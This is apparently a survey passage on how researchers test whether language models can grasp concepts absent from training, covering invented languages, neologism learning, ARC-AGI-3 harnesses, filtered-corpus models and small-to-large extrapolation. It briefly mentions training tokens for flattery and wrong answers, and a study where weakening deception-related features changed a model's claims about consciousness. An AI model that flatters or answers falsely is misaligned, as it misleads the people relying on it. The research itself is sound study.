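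Another of their findings is ambiguous for the same reason. On the harder puzzles, respelling lowered models' scores more when the language had more speakers. This could be due to models' greater knowledge of widely used languages or to tokenisers' better handling of them.

Knowledge of the languages evidently contributes to the drop, and harder tokenisation may too, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. One way to do this is to compare the six altered versions of each puzzle, which are all unfamiliar but will break into different numbers of tokens. If tokenisation matters, models should do worse on the versions with more tokens.

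### Three kinds of made-up language

A respelled puzzle still uses a real language. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) instead invented tasks resembling constructed languages, or conlangs. The term "stochastic parrot" dates from 2021 and describes a language model that produces fluent text without regard to meaning. Zimmerman and colleagues set out to refute a strong version of this view, in which surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything these models do.

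They described seven tasks in English, without examples of correct output, and ran each 50 times per model. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, OLMo 2, and a Llama 3 model with no post-training. None is a frontier model by 2026 standards. The tasks formed three families.

The models wrote stories in response to three prompts. The first asked for an ordinary English story. The second asked for the same thing but also listed letter pairs that are rare in English. The third presented those pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's typical output, rare pairs made up 0%, 0.2% and 57% of all letter pairs, respectively, so their presence in the prompt alone does not explain why GPT-4o used them. For Llama, the difference between the second and third prompts was not statistically reliable. The measure only counts letter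 pairs, so a page of meaningless strings could score as well as a story.

In the double-verb task, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A second version stressed that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning to the first. All the models produced some double verbs. Under the stricter instruction, the paired verbs were less similar in meaning, but the models also marked fewer verbs correctly. The drop in similarity is better evidence than the stories, because the models changed a relation between meanings that is common in normal English text.

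The models had to translate between two invented languages, or from English into a code of digits and punctuation. The translation tasks had answer keys, unlike the other tasks.

In one of the invented languages, the endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" mark the past, present and future. In the other they mark the future, past and present. The second language also uses a different word order and describes family relations in terms of time, so that Mary's mother is "she-before-Mary". The translation of "Mary spoke to Mary's mother" looks like this:

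| | Sentence |
|---|---|
| First language | Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw |
| Second language | Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary |

"Gjyqazk" means "speak" in both languages. In the second language, "px" means "she" and "mqi" means "before". A model that copied the ending "-qw" would put the event in the future.

All the models' outputs were closer to the answer key than random strings were. This is a low standard, because the input and the answer share "Mary" and the verb, so a model that copied the input would probably beat random strings too. Copying would have been a more informative comparison.

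The digit code removes this problem because the prompt spells out the numbers and shares no characters with the answer. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes 354075608095!-, where each 0 separates two words. In 354, the 3 stands for a pronoun, the 5 makes it female and the 4 makes it possessive, which gives "her". With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 produced some exact translations, and its median score was 0.65 on a similarity scale where 1 means the same character sequences as the answer. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

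Zimmerman and colleagues present their results as proof that models can follow the meaning of an instruction when it conflicts with familiar surface patterns, not as evidence of human-like understanding. Qwen3's exact translations support that claim well. Each translation task required it to combine about 15 instructions or more, and word associations would be unlikely to produce the right string by luck. The evidence for Llama is much weaker, which matters because Llama is the model closest to pure next-token prediction.

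The failures are harder to interpret. Most models did worse on the story in rare letter pairs, which had one main requirement, than on the double verbs, which had two or three. The hardest tasks also tended to have answers that tokenisers break into many pieces, a pattern Zimmerman and colleagues call exploratory. As with the respelled puzzles, it is unclear whether the models failed to grasp the rules or had trouble writing in such unusual strings.

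### How new were the made-up languages?

Zimmerman and colleagues checked for prior exposure by searching eight large collections of training text, the largest containing 4.6 trillion tokens, for phrases from their prompts and answers. They found one match, for a paraphrase of the rule that 0 separates words, on pages about embroidery software and email links. They also used a program that continues a text according to the exact sequences in these collections. In 11 of 12 trials on the translation tasks, its most likely continuations contained no part of the correct answer.

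These checks make it unlikely that the models recalled the answers, but they cannot exclude it. The developers of GPT-4o and Qwen3 have not disclosed their training data, so outsiders can't tell how closely it resembles the collections. A search for exact phrases can also miss a rule that is worded differently. During the pilot, ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of a rule weeks after the researchers had entered it. Zimmerman and colleagues think it very unlikely that their material reached the tested models this way, but they can't rule it out.

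The elements of the languages were not new. The terms "conlang" and "constructed language" occur about 420,000 times in the largest collection, and many ordinary texts explain tense, possession and word order. The tests therefore show that a model can recombine such elements under unfamiliar rules, but they can't show that it learned what "past" means from the test.

### Teaching a model a new word

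A researcher can avoid awkward spelling by giving the model a new word that is a single token. In Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, the main model is Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google. The method has four steps:

1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary. Its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, starts as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word such as "accurate".
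2. Collect questions that end with a request for, say, a "~concept answer", where "~concept" is the new token, and pair them with answers that share some feature, such as being one sentence long.
3. Train only the new embedding, so that these answers become more likely. Every other weight stays fixed.
4. Ask the model what the new word means.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this with seven simple features, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers. They measured how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples the new word closed:

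share of gap closed = (x − base) / (training − base)

Here x is the average score with the new word, "base" is the average without it and "training" is the average in the training examples. Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences without the new word, and the training examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, shortening answers to about two sentences. The average over the seven features was 92%, although a word trained on long answers closed only 36% of its gap.

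The model's descriptions of the new words are more surprising, because the training examples contained no definitions. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Hewitt and colleagues tested such descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the new word. The longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average.

This test measures whether a description produces the same behaviour, not whether it is accurate. For example, if the training examples were fluent but false, an instruction to give garbled answers would also produce wrong answers. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word it was trained to associate with single-sentence answers. Asking for a "lack answer" shortened Gemma's answers to an average of 15.8 sentences and also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's, though a person would be unlikely to understand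 "lack" this way.

Gemma also used one new word better than it described it. The word stood for answers that use "like" very often. Using the word closed the whole gap, but Gemma's description of it closed only 32%, so a test of definitions alone would have underestimated Gemma here. Mancoridis and colleagues found the reverse, with models that could define a concept but often failed to use it.

Neologism learning gives researchers more control than an ordinary prompt because they know every example used to teach the word. But the rest of the model is frozen, so the new embedding mostly relies on abilities the model already has. Gemma, for example, could write short answers before it had a new word for them. The experiment shows how a model connects a new word to behaviour it can already produce, but provides little evidence about how it would acquire a concept it lacked. *Discussing Learned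 Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work, adds that nobody has yet established when models can describe what they have learned this way, and suggests that such descriptions may be harder to produce for tasks that depend less on particular words.

### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces ARC's grid puzzles with small interactive games. The system receives no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of the games, but the best frontier model scored about 0.5% at release.

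To play such a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that shows it the state of the game, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play stays in its context, the text it can draw on at each step. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context.

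The two results came out on the same day, so the 37-point difference was not progress over time. ARC Prize uses the standard figure to compare models, which is fair to developers who have no special harness. But a low score on the standard harness does not necessarily mean that a model failed to grasp a game's rules. It may have worked out a rule early and then lost its notes when the harness shortened the record. The higher score is also ambiguous, because it is partly due to software that helps the model keep track of what it has found.

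Researchers could test this with games short enough for the whole record to fit in the model's context. If the gap between the harnesses disappeared on those games, memory would be a more likely explanation for it than a failure to discover the rules.

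## Can a language model be trained on ordinary text from which a concept has been removed?

Invented words and rules let researchers control the test, but not what the model read during training. A controlled-corpus model is a language model trained on natural text that researchers have selected or filtered so that certain content is absent or its amount is known. Because the text is otherwise ordinary, the model learns to read and write, so researchers can question it in words.

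To train a model that has never read about inverses, researchers first have to decide what to exclude. A textbook chapter on inverse functions clearly has to go, but it is less clear whether to remove the word "undo" or a story in which someone ties a knot and then unties it. Next, they need a program that can find such passages in millions of documents. They remove the passages, usually add other text to keep the total amount the same, and train the model. They check for leaks by searching the remaining text and by testing the model on material it should not have seen. For comparison, they train a twin, a model with the same design and training procedure but unfiltered text. The difference between the twins' scores estimates τ, here the effect of leaving out the text.

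### A phrase that breaks the usual rule

Much of this work concerns grammar and uses small amounts of text. The BabyLM Challenge, first held in 2023, asked participants to train language models on at most 100 million words. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bigger is not always better* that children in the United States hear fewer words than that before adolescence. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion tokens.

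The limit matters because some linguists have long argued that children hear too little language to work out grammar without inborn knowledge. A network that learns a grammatical rule is evidence against this only if it was trained on about as much text as a child hears, not thousands of times more. A training set that large may also include linguistics textbooks that discuss the test sentences. The best BabyLM models came within a few percentage points of people at judging which sentences are grammatical, although Wilcox and colleagues add that the training methods often bore little resemblance to how children learn.

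In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) used the BabyLM text to study phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. A search program found 2,448 of them, in about 0.02% of the text's 11.5 million utterances. Misra and Mahowald trained some transformers on the full text and others on a version without these phrases, adding other text to keep the number of tokens equal.

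The models then had to prefer new phrases of this type to four spoiled versions of each, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". The score for a phrase C was

SLOR(C) = (1 / |C|) · log( p_m(C | prefix) / p_u(C) )

Here |C| is the length of the phrase, p_m is the probability the model assigns to the phrase given the preceding words, and p_u is the phrase's probability based only on how common its individual words are. Including p_u keeps the score from penalising phrases that contain rare words. An answer counted as correct only if the proper phrase scored higher than all four corrupted ones.

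Models trained on the full text were right about 70% of the time, compared with 47% for models that had seen none of the phrases. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. If a model scored all five phrases at random, the proper one would come first 20% of the time. That is a fairer baseline, and 47% is still well above it.

The search program may have missed some phrases, since it found 17 of 18 in the final check by hand. To see whether such leaks could matter, Misra and Mahowald put 300 of the phrases in an order that English does not allow. If 300 examples were enough to teach a pattern, the models should have improved on the false order, but their scores hardly changed. Misra and Mahowald also trained models on text in which all the phrases had the order "five beautiful a days". Even with more than two thousand examples, these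 models scored only 37% on that order, so it was harder to learn than the real phrase was with no examples.

The remaining text must therefore have contained something that helped. To find out what, Misra and Mahowald also removed or rebalanced other kinds of text:

| What they removed | Example | Number found | Effect on the missing phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" and similar words before an adjective, number and plural noun | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | Almost none |
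| "A few", "a couple" or "a dozen" before a plural noun | a few plums | 55,373 | Large |
| The row above, plus other amounts treated as singular | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 | Large |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" or "an" | | 571,874 | Large |

Removing an equally large amount of unrelated text did less harm. The second and third rows suggest that the models had learned something fairly abstract, that English can treat several things as one amount. The last row suggests a simpler cause, because adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do. A model could therefore prefer "a beautiful five days" to "a five beautiful days" without treating the days as one amount. Even models that only count sequences of up to four words were sensitive to this change, although they got none of the full test items right. Part of the 47% may therefore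 come from this difference in word frequency. Misra and Mahowald also tested only whether the models preferred the right form, not whether they could interpret it.

### Where the indirect evidence is

*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) explains the distinction between direct and indirect evidence, which this research relies on. Direct evidence for a rule is sentences that demonstrate it, while indirect evidence is sentences from which a learner has to infer it. Removing direct evidence is fairly easy for a well-defined construction, but removing all the indirect evidence is much harder.

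In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize* (2024), Patil, Jumelet and colleagues applied the method to many constructions, writing 15 filters for a collection of about three million sentences from Wikipedia. One filter removed every sentence whose subject contained a prepositional phrase, such as "a sketch of lights". They then tested whether a model trained on the remaining sentences preferred "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" to "A sketch of lights don't appear". The model could still have learned from other sentences that a verb agrees with the main noun of its subject, and that "of lights" can follow a noun without becoming the main noun.

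The experiment used 160 models of about 67 million parameters each, built on two types of network. Most filters lowered accuracy on the matching test only slightly, with a few exceptions, including prepositional phrases. Accuracy understates the loss, because the filtered models generally scored the right sentence above the wrong one by a smaller margin but still passed if the margin had been wide to begin with.

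In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later looked for the sentences that made this possible. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's behaviour would change if one training sentence counted for more or less. For each of the 15 constructions, they set aside the direct evidence, chose the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the text) and trained new models without them. In all 15 cases, accuracy fell more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences chosen for a different construction lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the chosen sentences were not just generally useful.

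The influential sentences tended to resemble the missing construction more in structure than in wording. But accuracy generally fell most where the original models had already done badly. On one type of question, these models were right only 31% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so they had not grasped the rule even before their accuracy fell further. Dai and colleagues also mention studies in which models generalised weakly or not at all.

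These results help answer whether models can generalise, but they also suggest that removing a concept from training text is difficult. Deleting every sentence that mentions the concept may leave thousands of others from which a model can reconstruct it.

Grammar may be an unusually easy case, however. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small models on about 2.8 million tokens of transcribed speech from around 20 young children. One of the models chose the grammatical sentence 67% of the time, but did no better than guessing on basic knowledge of the world, or on whether a new kind of thing inherits the properties of the larger category it belongs to. This shows that a model can learn some grammar well before it learns much about meaning, though it doesn't rule out that a model could learn such knowledge from more text.

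### A model limited to elementary school

For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 88 billion tokens of text suitable for American elementary schools, from kindergarten to grade 5. This text excludes whole subjects, such as algebra and quantum physics, rather than just one construction. The model is fluent enough to answer open-ended questions.

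The text came from a large collection of educational web pages. A first filter discarded pages where more than 5% of the words are typically learned after age 12. Having a language model judge every page would have cost about $46 million, so Li and colleagues used a model to label a sample of pages and trained cheaper classifiers on those labels. Further filters removed pages with advanced mathematical notation or terms typical of higher grades.

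On a set of school texts with known grade levels, the filters let through nothing above grade 5 but rejected about 65% of the suitable texts. On a second set, they kept 2.48% of 6,000 passages above grade 5, and only three of those kept contained a concept that was really too advanced. A search of the final training text for 126 advanced phrases found matches in 0.09% of the passages. If those passages are of average length, they amount to about 79 million tokens, almost as much as a whole BabyLM collection. A matching passage doesn't necessarily explain the concept, but that much text could still contain a lot of evidence about it.

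The twin, trained on unfiltered pages from the same collection, could explain Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in quantum mechanics, but LittleLearner answered that it "is a cat with two faces". In mathematics, the two models performed similarly on elementary problems, but the gap widened with each higher grade. Even with 1,024 attempts at each grade 8 problem, LittleLearner solved fewer than half as many as its twin.

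Li and colleagues tried three ways to close the gap:

- **A larger model.** Going from 0.6 to 5 billion parameters helped within elementary school and somewhat in grades 6 and 7, but hardly at all in grade 8.
- **More training.** Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems helped only modestly beyond grade 5, and it made no difference whether the problems included advanced ones.
- **Examples in the prompt.** Three worked examples of each type of problem brought a small gain within elementary school and none beyond it.

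Li and colleagues conclude that filtering the pretraining text limited what the model could do in these tests. This seems right for the methods they tried, but other causes may have contributed. Reinforcement learning strengthens good answers that a model already gives sometimes, so it helps little if the model almost never solves a problem. A model of this size may also be poor at learning from examples in a prompt, as they acknowledge. The filters also removed algebraic notation, so LittleLearner may fail some grade 8 problems because it cannot read them.

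Misra and Mahowald's models recovered a missing phrase, while LittleLearner did not recover missing mathematics. Filtering may explain much of the difference. Misra and Mahowald removed 2,448 phrases and left tens of thousands of closely related ones in place, whereas Li and colleagues removed entire subjects along with much harmless text nearby. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since preferring one word order to another is easier than solving an equation.

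Such heavy filtering can leave a model's general abilities intact if the target is narrow. The page for *deep ignorance unfiltered* describes a set of 18 models with 6.9 billion parameters each, one trained on unfiltered text and the others with filtering or other safety measures. Filtering kept out undesirable knowledge without lowering general performance. But a concept such as "inverse" or "cause" is a broader target than that body of knowledge, because it turns up in text on all kinds of subjects.

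### A model from 1930

Another way to exclude content is to train only on text from before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Books, newspapers, patents and court decisions from that period can explain algebra but not how to program a digital computer. A twin model, trained on modern web pages, has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation.

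Levine and colleagues tested several such pairs of models on short problems in Python, a modern programming language. Each prompt included a few other Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The old-text models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though their scores rose slightly with size. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

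One correct program decoded a cipher. The prompt contained code that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet and an instruction to write a function that reverses it. The model returned the same code with a plus sign changed to a minus sign, which Levine and colleagues say "suggests an understanding of inverse functions". Copying the encoder unchanged would have failed because a shift of five, unlike rot-13, is not its own inverse.

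The evidence is still thin. In 100 attempts, a model that copies the code and occasionally alters a character might produce the minus sign by chance. It would help to know how many attempts contained the minus sign and how many contained changes that failed. A harder cipher would also help, such as the earlier one that shifts the letters and then reverses the word, because changing one sign would not decode it.

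Even a convincing success would not show that a model can form the concept of an inverse without having read about it. People wrote about ciphers, subtraction and inverse functions long before 1931, so the training text could include all three. Only Python was supposed to be new, which makes the experiment similar to an invented-rule test, but with better grounds for thinking that the rules were absent from the training text.

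Those grounds are not perfect. Levine and colleagues report leaks, even though they describe models of this kind as free of contamination by construction. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal laws. The 13-billion version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training text through misdated modern documents, or through introductions and footnotes added later to old books. These leaks don't show that the model was trained on Python code, but a filter that missed texts from the late 1940s could have missed later ones too.

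Claude models are another source of modern influence on the chat version. Levine and colleagues first trained this version on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used one Claude model to score its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the numbered lists typical of websites.

The model trained on old text also differs from its twin in more than its lack of modern ideas. The software that converted the scanned pages to text made many errors. In one experiment, models trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on text that people had transcribed, and simple corrections raised this to 70%. The old text also covers different subjects. On general tests, removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap between the twins.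 The remaining gap could come from scanning errors, different subjects or missing modern ideas.

### Ten experiments in one training run

Each new concept normally requires another full training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reduced the computation needed by placing ten experiments in one run. Their main model had about 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens. The experiments changed only 1.8% of the text, and an existing model trained without them served as the twin.

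One experiment added facts about invented people and things. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to these facts and adjusted how often they appeared in later training text. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about them correctly. Another experiment replaced 0.09% of the training text with school mathematics problems. The model became much better at such problems and could solve some that needed more steps than any it had trained on. Five other experiments replicated earlier studies, each of which had used its own training run.

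Combining experiments is sound only if they don't disturb one another. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i when the run contains the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

Yᵢ({i}) and Yᵢ({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every experiment i and every set T of the others. In the example of the invented facts, the model should answer questions about them equally well whether or not its training text also contains the mathematics problems. If this holds for all the experiments, comparing the combined run with the twin gives the effect of each one.

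Bordt and Pawelczyk test for interference in short runs, since checking every combination in full would defeat the purpose. They briefly continue training a partly trained model with about 1% of the text replaced by material from one experiment, then measure the outcomes of all ten experiments. They repeat this for each experiment, and once with all of them together. This produces a table showing how much each experiment affects every other.

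The procedure was first tried on well-known benchmarks to check that it could detect interference. Training on the answers to one science test raised accuracy on a harder version of the test by 6.2 percentage points, so the procedure can detect real links. It found no significant links between the ten experiments, though it was not suitable for one of them, which concerned word-for-word memorisation. Short runs could also miss effects that build up slowly over a whole training run.

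The approach is better suited to adding a small amount of material, such as an invented concept whose every appearance the researchers have planned, than to removing a concept that appears throughout ordinary language. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that changing a large part of the text may alter the model's overall behaviour, and that experiments on similar abilities may interfere with each other. For example, removing "inverse" and "negative number" in the same run would make it hard to tell which removal caused a later failure with subtraction.

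### Removing consciousness

Consciousness is the hardest case proposed so far. A model's claims about its own experience may be imitation, and the findings on such claims are mixed. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) reports that models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters tended to deny being conscious, and that probes gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found that GPT, Claude and Gemini models consistently described subjective experience when prompts kept them focused on themselves. Both the denials and the descriptions could come from training.

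The astrophysicist Edwin Turner and the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a test in 2017 that tries to avoid this problem. A tester asks the system increasingly difficult questions about ideas that people grasp easily because they have experiences, such as whether it could survive the destruction of its body or whether two minds could swap bodies. At the most demanding level, the tester looks for signs that the system arrives at such ideas without prompting. Turner and Schneider would prevent the system from learning about consciousness beforehand, a condition that no ordinary language model meets.

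A model proposed in 2026 would come closer. Its two proposers want to train it on text filtered to remove any mention of consciousness or similar ideas, and they estimate that the computing would cost $3 million to $30 million. They would probably aim for a trillion parameters, because other researchers have told them that interesting forms of introspection appear only in models with at least 70 billion. Preparing the text for a model of that size would cost about $1 million more. An independent tester would try to get passages about consciousness past the filter, and the proposers would publish both the filtered text and the removed passages. They would start with a small trial, ideally for under $100,000.

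The 70-billion-parameter threshold is uncertain. Another researcher has already trained models with about 3 billion parameters and plans final versions with about 8 billion. Making the filters reliable has been difficult. The researcher wants to release all the training text and models, which would let others search for passages that the filters missed. Neither project appears to have published results by early October 2026.

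The proposers hope to settle disputes such as how to interpret a model's claims about its own consciousness. Researchers have found that a model was more likely to claim to be conscious when they weakened internal features associated with deception, and more likely to deny it when they strengthened them. The model may be conscious and represent its denials as lies. Or it may have learned from human text that writers are conscious, so that a denial resembles a lie whether or not it is one. A model that had never read about consciousness might help decide between these explanations, but only if the filter removed the assumption that writers are conscious as well as explicit discussions of consciousness.

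The main difficulty with a light filter is that the remaining text can still convey the concept. Novels are full of characters who wonder, remember, pretend and keep secrets. Someone who writes "I couldn't stop thinking about it" conveys the idea of an inner life without using the word "consciousness". The grammar experiments suggest that models can make good use of such indirect evidence. If a model trained on lightly filtered text began to talk about its inner life, it might have reconstructed the idea from the way people talk about theirs.

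A heavy filter would have to remove most fiction, diaries and conversation, and the resulting model might not understand the tester's questions. LittleLearner's cat with two faces shows what can happen when a model is asked about something outside its training text. With such a model, a strange answer about experience would be evidence of what the filter had removed rather than of the model's inner states.

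The researcher with the smaller project hopes to avoid special vocabulary by testing for peculiar intuitions. For example, people find it meaningful to ask whether someone else might see green where they see red. They also think they can be wrong about what an experience represents but not about having it. If a model shared several of these intuitions without having read about them, that would be more striking than a bare claim to be conscious. But the training text would also have to exclude the ordinary sources of these intuitions, such as stories about ghosts, dreams and people who wake up in another body.

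Even with a flawless filter, a model could have the concept of experience without having experiences. It might develop the concept because doing so helps it predict what people will say and do. A negative result would also be inconclusive, since a person who had never heard anyone mention consciousness might never bring it up either. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* argues more generally that conclusive direct evidence is impossible because no outside observer can see whether a system has experiences.

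One proposed control is to use the same procedure to remove a concept unrelated to consciousness, such as love, and see how readily a model recovers it. If the model recovers both concepts to a similar extent, the experiment has probably measured how well models reconstruct missing concepts in general. If it recovers consciousness much more readily, the reason could still be that the remaining text contains more indirect evidence for consciousness than for love. Researchers would therefore need several control concepts and a measure of the evidence left for each.

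Because a language model has no body, it would also be useful to test a bodily sensation such as itching. Researchers could remove every mention of itching from the training text and then check whether the model attributes itching to itself. If it did so as readily as it attributed awareness to itself, its reports of awareness would probably come from human text as well.

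## Do findings from small controlled models hold in large ones?

The most direct test is to make a prediction from small models, then train large ones to check it. Few researchers can afford this, so most people who cite a clean-room result in an argument about frontier models are extrapolating without testing. The existing evidence is mixed. Predictions about which network design learns better have held up fairly well, but conclusions about what networks can or can't generalise have often depended on how varied the training was.

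### Predictions checked in much larger models

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, checked whether his findings from small models held in larger ones. In earlier work he had trained models with fewer than 100 million parameters on synthetic tasks and compared how readily different network designs learned. He then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of web text. Each of the largest runs cost about $100,000. A small synthetic run costs 100 to 1,000 times less than one of the 64.

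The comparison involved two families of network. Transformers can look back at every earlier token through a mechanism called attention. Linear models instead keep a memory of fixed size, which they update with each new token. Allen-Zhu had also devised the Canon layer, a cheap addition that mixes each token's activations with those of the three tokens before it. His main predictions fared as follows:

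| Prediction from the small models | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Held in all eight matched comparisons |
| With Canon layers, the simplest linear model matches a more elaborate one | Differences within the noise | Held, to within 0.3 points on average |
| Linear models are worse at retrieving facts from their input | A gap, but less convincing | Held at every size |
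| Linear models are slower to learn to combine linked facts | Every model failed | Nearly every model was close to guessing |

Canon layers raised the transformers' average over 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. At 8 billion parameters, a transformer with these layers matched an ordinary one's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving, with about 28% less training text. In the retrieval test, a model read five people's birth years scattered through 500 tokens of Wikipedia text and had to repeat one of them. The transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time and the linear models between 72% and 98%, although the two families did about equally well on the standard benchmarks.

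The middle column shows that medium-sized experiments can mislead. A run with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, which is typical of academic research, did not show the benefit of Canon layers that had appeared in tiny models on synthetic tasks, even though the larger run looks more realistic. The benefit appeared when models of the same size trained on at least ten times as much text from a better collection. Allen-Zhu cannot say whether the amount or the quality of the text made the difference.

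However, Allen-Zhu invented the Canon layers he is testing, designed the small tasks and chose which predictions to list. His transformers with Canon layers also encode word order differently from the ordinary ones, so the gain can't be attributed to Canon layers alone. A weak baseline probably doesn't explain the gain, though, because his ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher than one that Nvidia trained on the same data. He has also published the code and results of all 64 runs.

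A ranking of network designs is also easier to apply to large models than a finding about a concept. The ranking holds as long as the better design still performs better in large models, whatever the models have learned. To apply a finding about "inverse" or "cause", researchers need evidence that the large model has learned the same thing as the small one.

### A question that takes seven sentences

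The last row of the table comes closest to testing a concept. Suppose a model reads that Ann was born in 1987, Bob in 1962 and Cara in 2004. It then reads that Dan was born in the same year as Ann, Eve in the same year as Cara, and Finn in the same year as Bob. To work out when Dan was born, the model has to follow one link, from Dan to Ann, and then look up Ann's year.

Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. When the question contained no unrelated text, every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five percentage points of that. Those transformers reached about 50%, the score a model would get by ruling out one year and guessing between the other two. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the question.

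Yet a transformer with Canon layers and fewer than 100 million parameters had quickly become almost perfect at a synthetic task that requires following several such links. That model was trained on the skill throughout, whereas the large ones had to learn it from web text. The small experiment correctly showed that a transformer can learn to combine linked facts, but it would have been a poor guide to whether transformers 80 times larger had learned to do so.

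These results don't describe frontier models either. Allen-Zhu tested base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. The models had to answer within ten tokens, which left little room to write out the intermediate step. Frontier models in 2026 have had much more training and can usually reason at length before they answer.

### How varied experience changes what a network learns

Small models usually train on narrow data, and that narrowness can matter more than the models' size. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*. Their agents, neural networks that see and act in a simulated world, had to follow instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". The agents learned to lift ten objects but practised putting only three of them on the bed, and were then tested on putting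 the other seven there.

Agents trained in a three-dimensional room succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 40% for agents trained in a flat grid seen from above. The logic of the task was the same in both worlds, and both groups had learned the training instructions almost perfectly.

Networks may not need a realistic world in order to generalise. When Hill and colleagues made the view move with the agent in a flat grid, the success rate rose to 60%, so most of the difference came from the viewpoint, which is easy to change. In a second task, which tested new combinations of colour and shape, agents scored 97% in three dimensions and 91% in two. With only five agents in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

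Another comparison used the same colours and shapes but changed how much the network could see. A network that had to choose between two objects from a single still picture was correct on about 80% of the new combinations. An agent that could move around and look at the objects from many positions was correct every time.

The number of examples mattered as well. Hill and colleagues taught agents to obey instructions such as "find something that is not a box" in a room with two objects, where guessing would succeed half the time. They then tested the agents on "not" with words that had never followed it in training:

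| Words practised with "not" | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with other words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With six words, the agents did worse than guessing because they tended to go to the object they should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that these agents had learned "not a box" as a name for the other objects they had practised with. A researcher who had tried only the smallest version might have reported that such networks can't learn negation. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents likewise failed to describe new combinations of attributes in a small world but succeeded in a larger one.

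Sometimes the change is abrupt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to work out a linear rule from examples in the prompt. In the simplest case, the rule is y = wx, and the model has to infer the slope w from a few pairs of x and y. A model that has memorised the slopes w₁, w₂ and so on from its training can estimate the slope as

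ŵ = Σᵢ p(wᵢ | examples) · wᵢ

where p(wᵢ | examples) is the probability of each known slope given the examples. Suppose the known slopes are 1, 2 and 5, and the prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6). The true slope is 3, but this model can only weigh up the slopes it knows. The slope 2 fits best, so for x = 3 the model will answer about 6 instead of 9. A model with a general method treats every slope as possible and answers 9.

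The transformers trained on few different tasks behaved like the first kind of model, and those trained on many came close to the second. *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, a summary by Andrew Lampinen, who also worked on the study of agents, describes the change as a sharp transition. Measurements on one side of such a transition do little to predict behavior on the other.

This is a reason to distrust extrapolation from any single small world, but small worlds are still useful, because finding the transition required a setting in which the experimenters could change the number of tasks and keep the rest the same. Before concluding from a clean-room failure that a type of network can't learn a concept, researchers could repeat the experiment with much more varied training data.

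### Skills that stay where the model practised them

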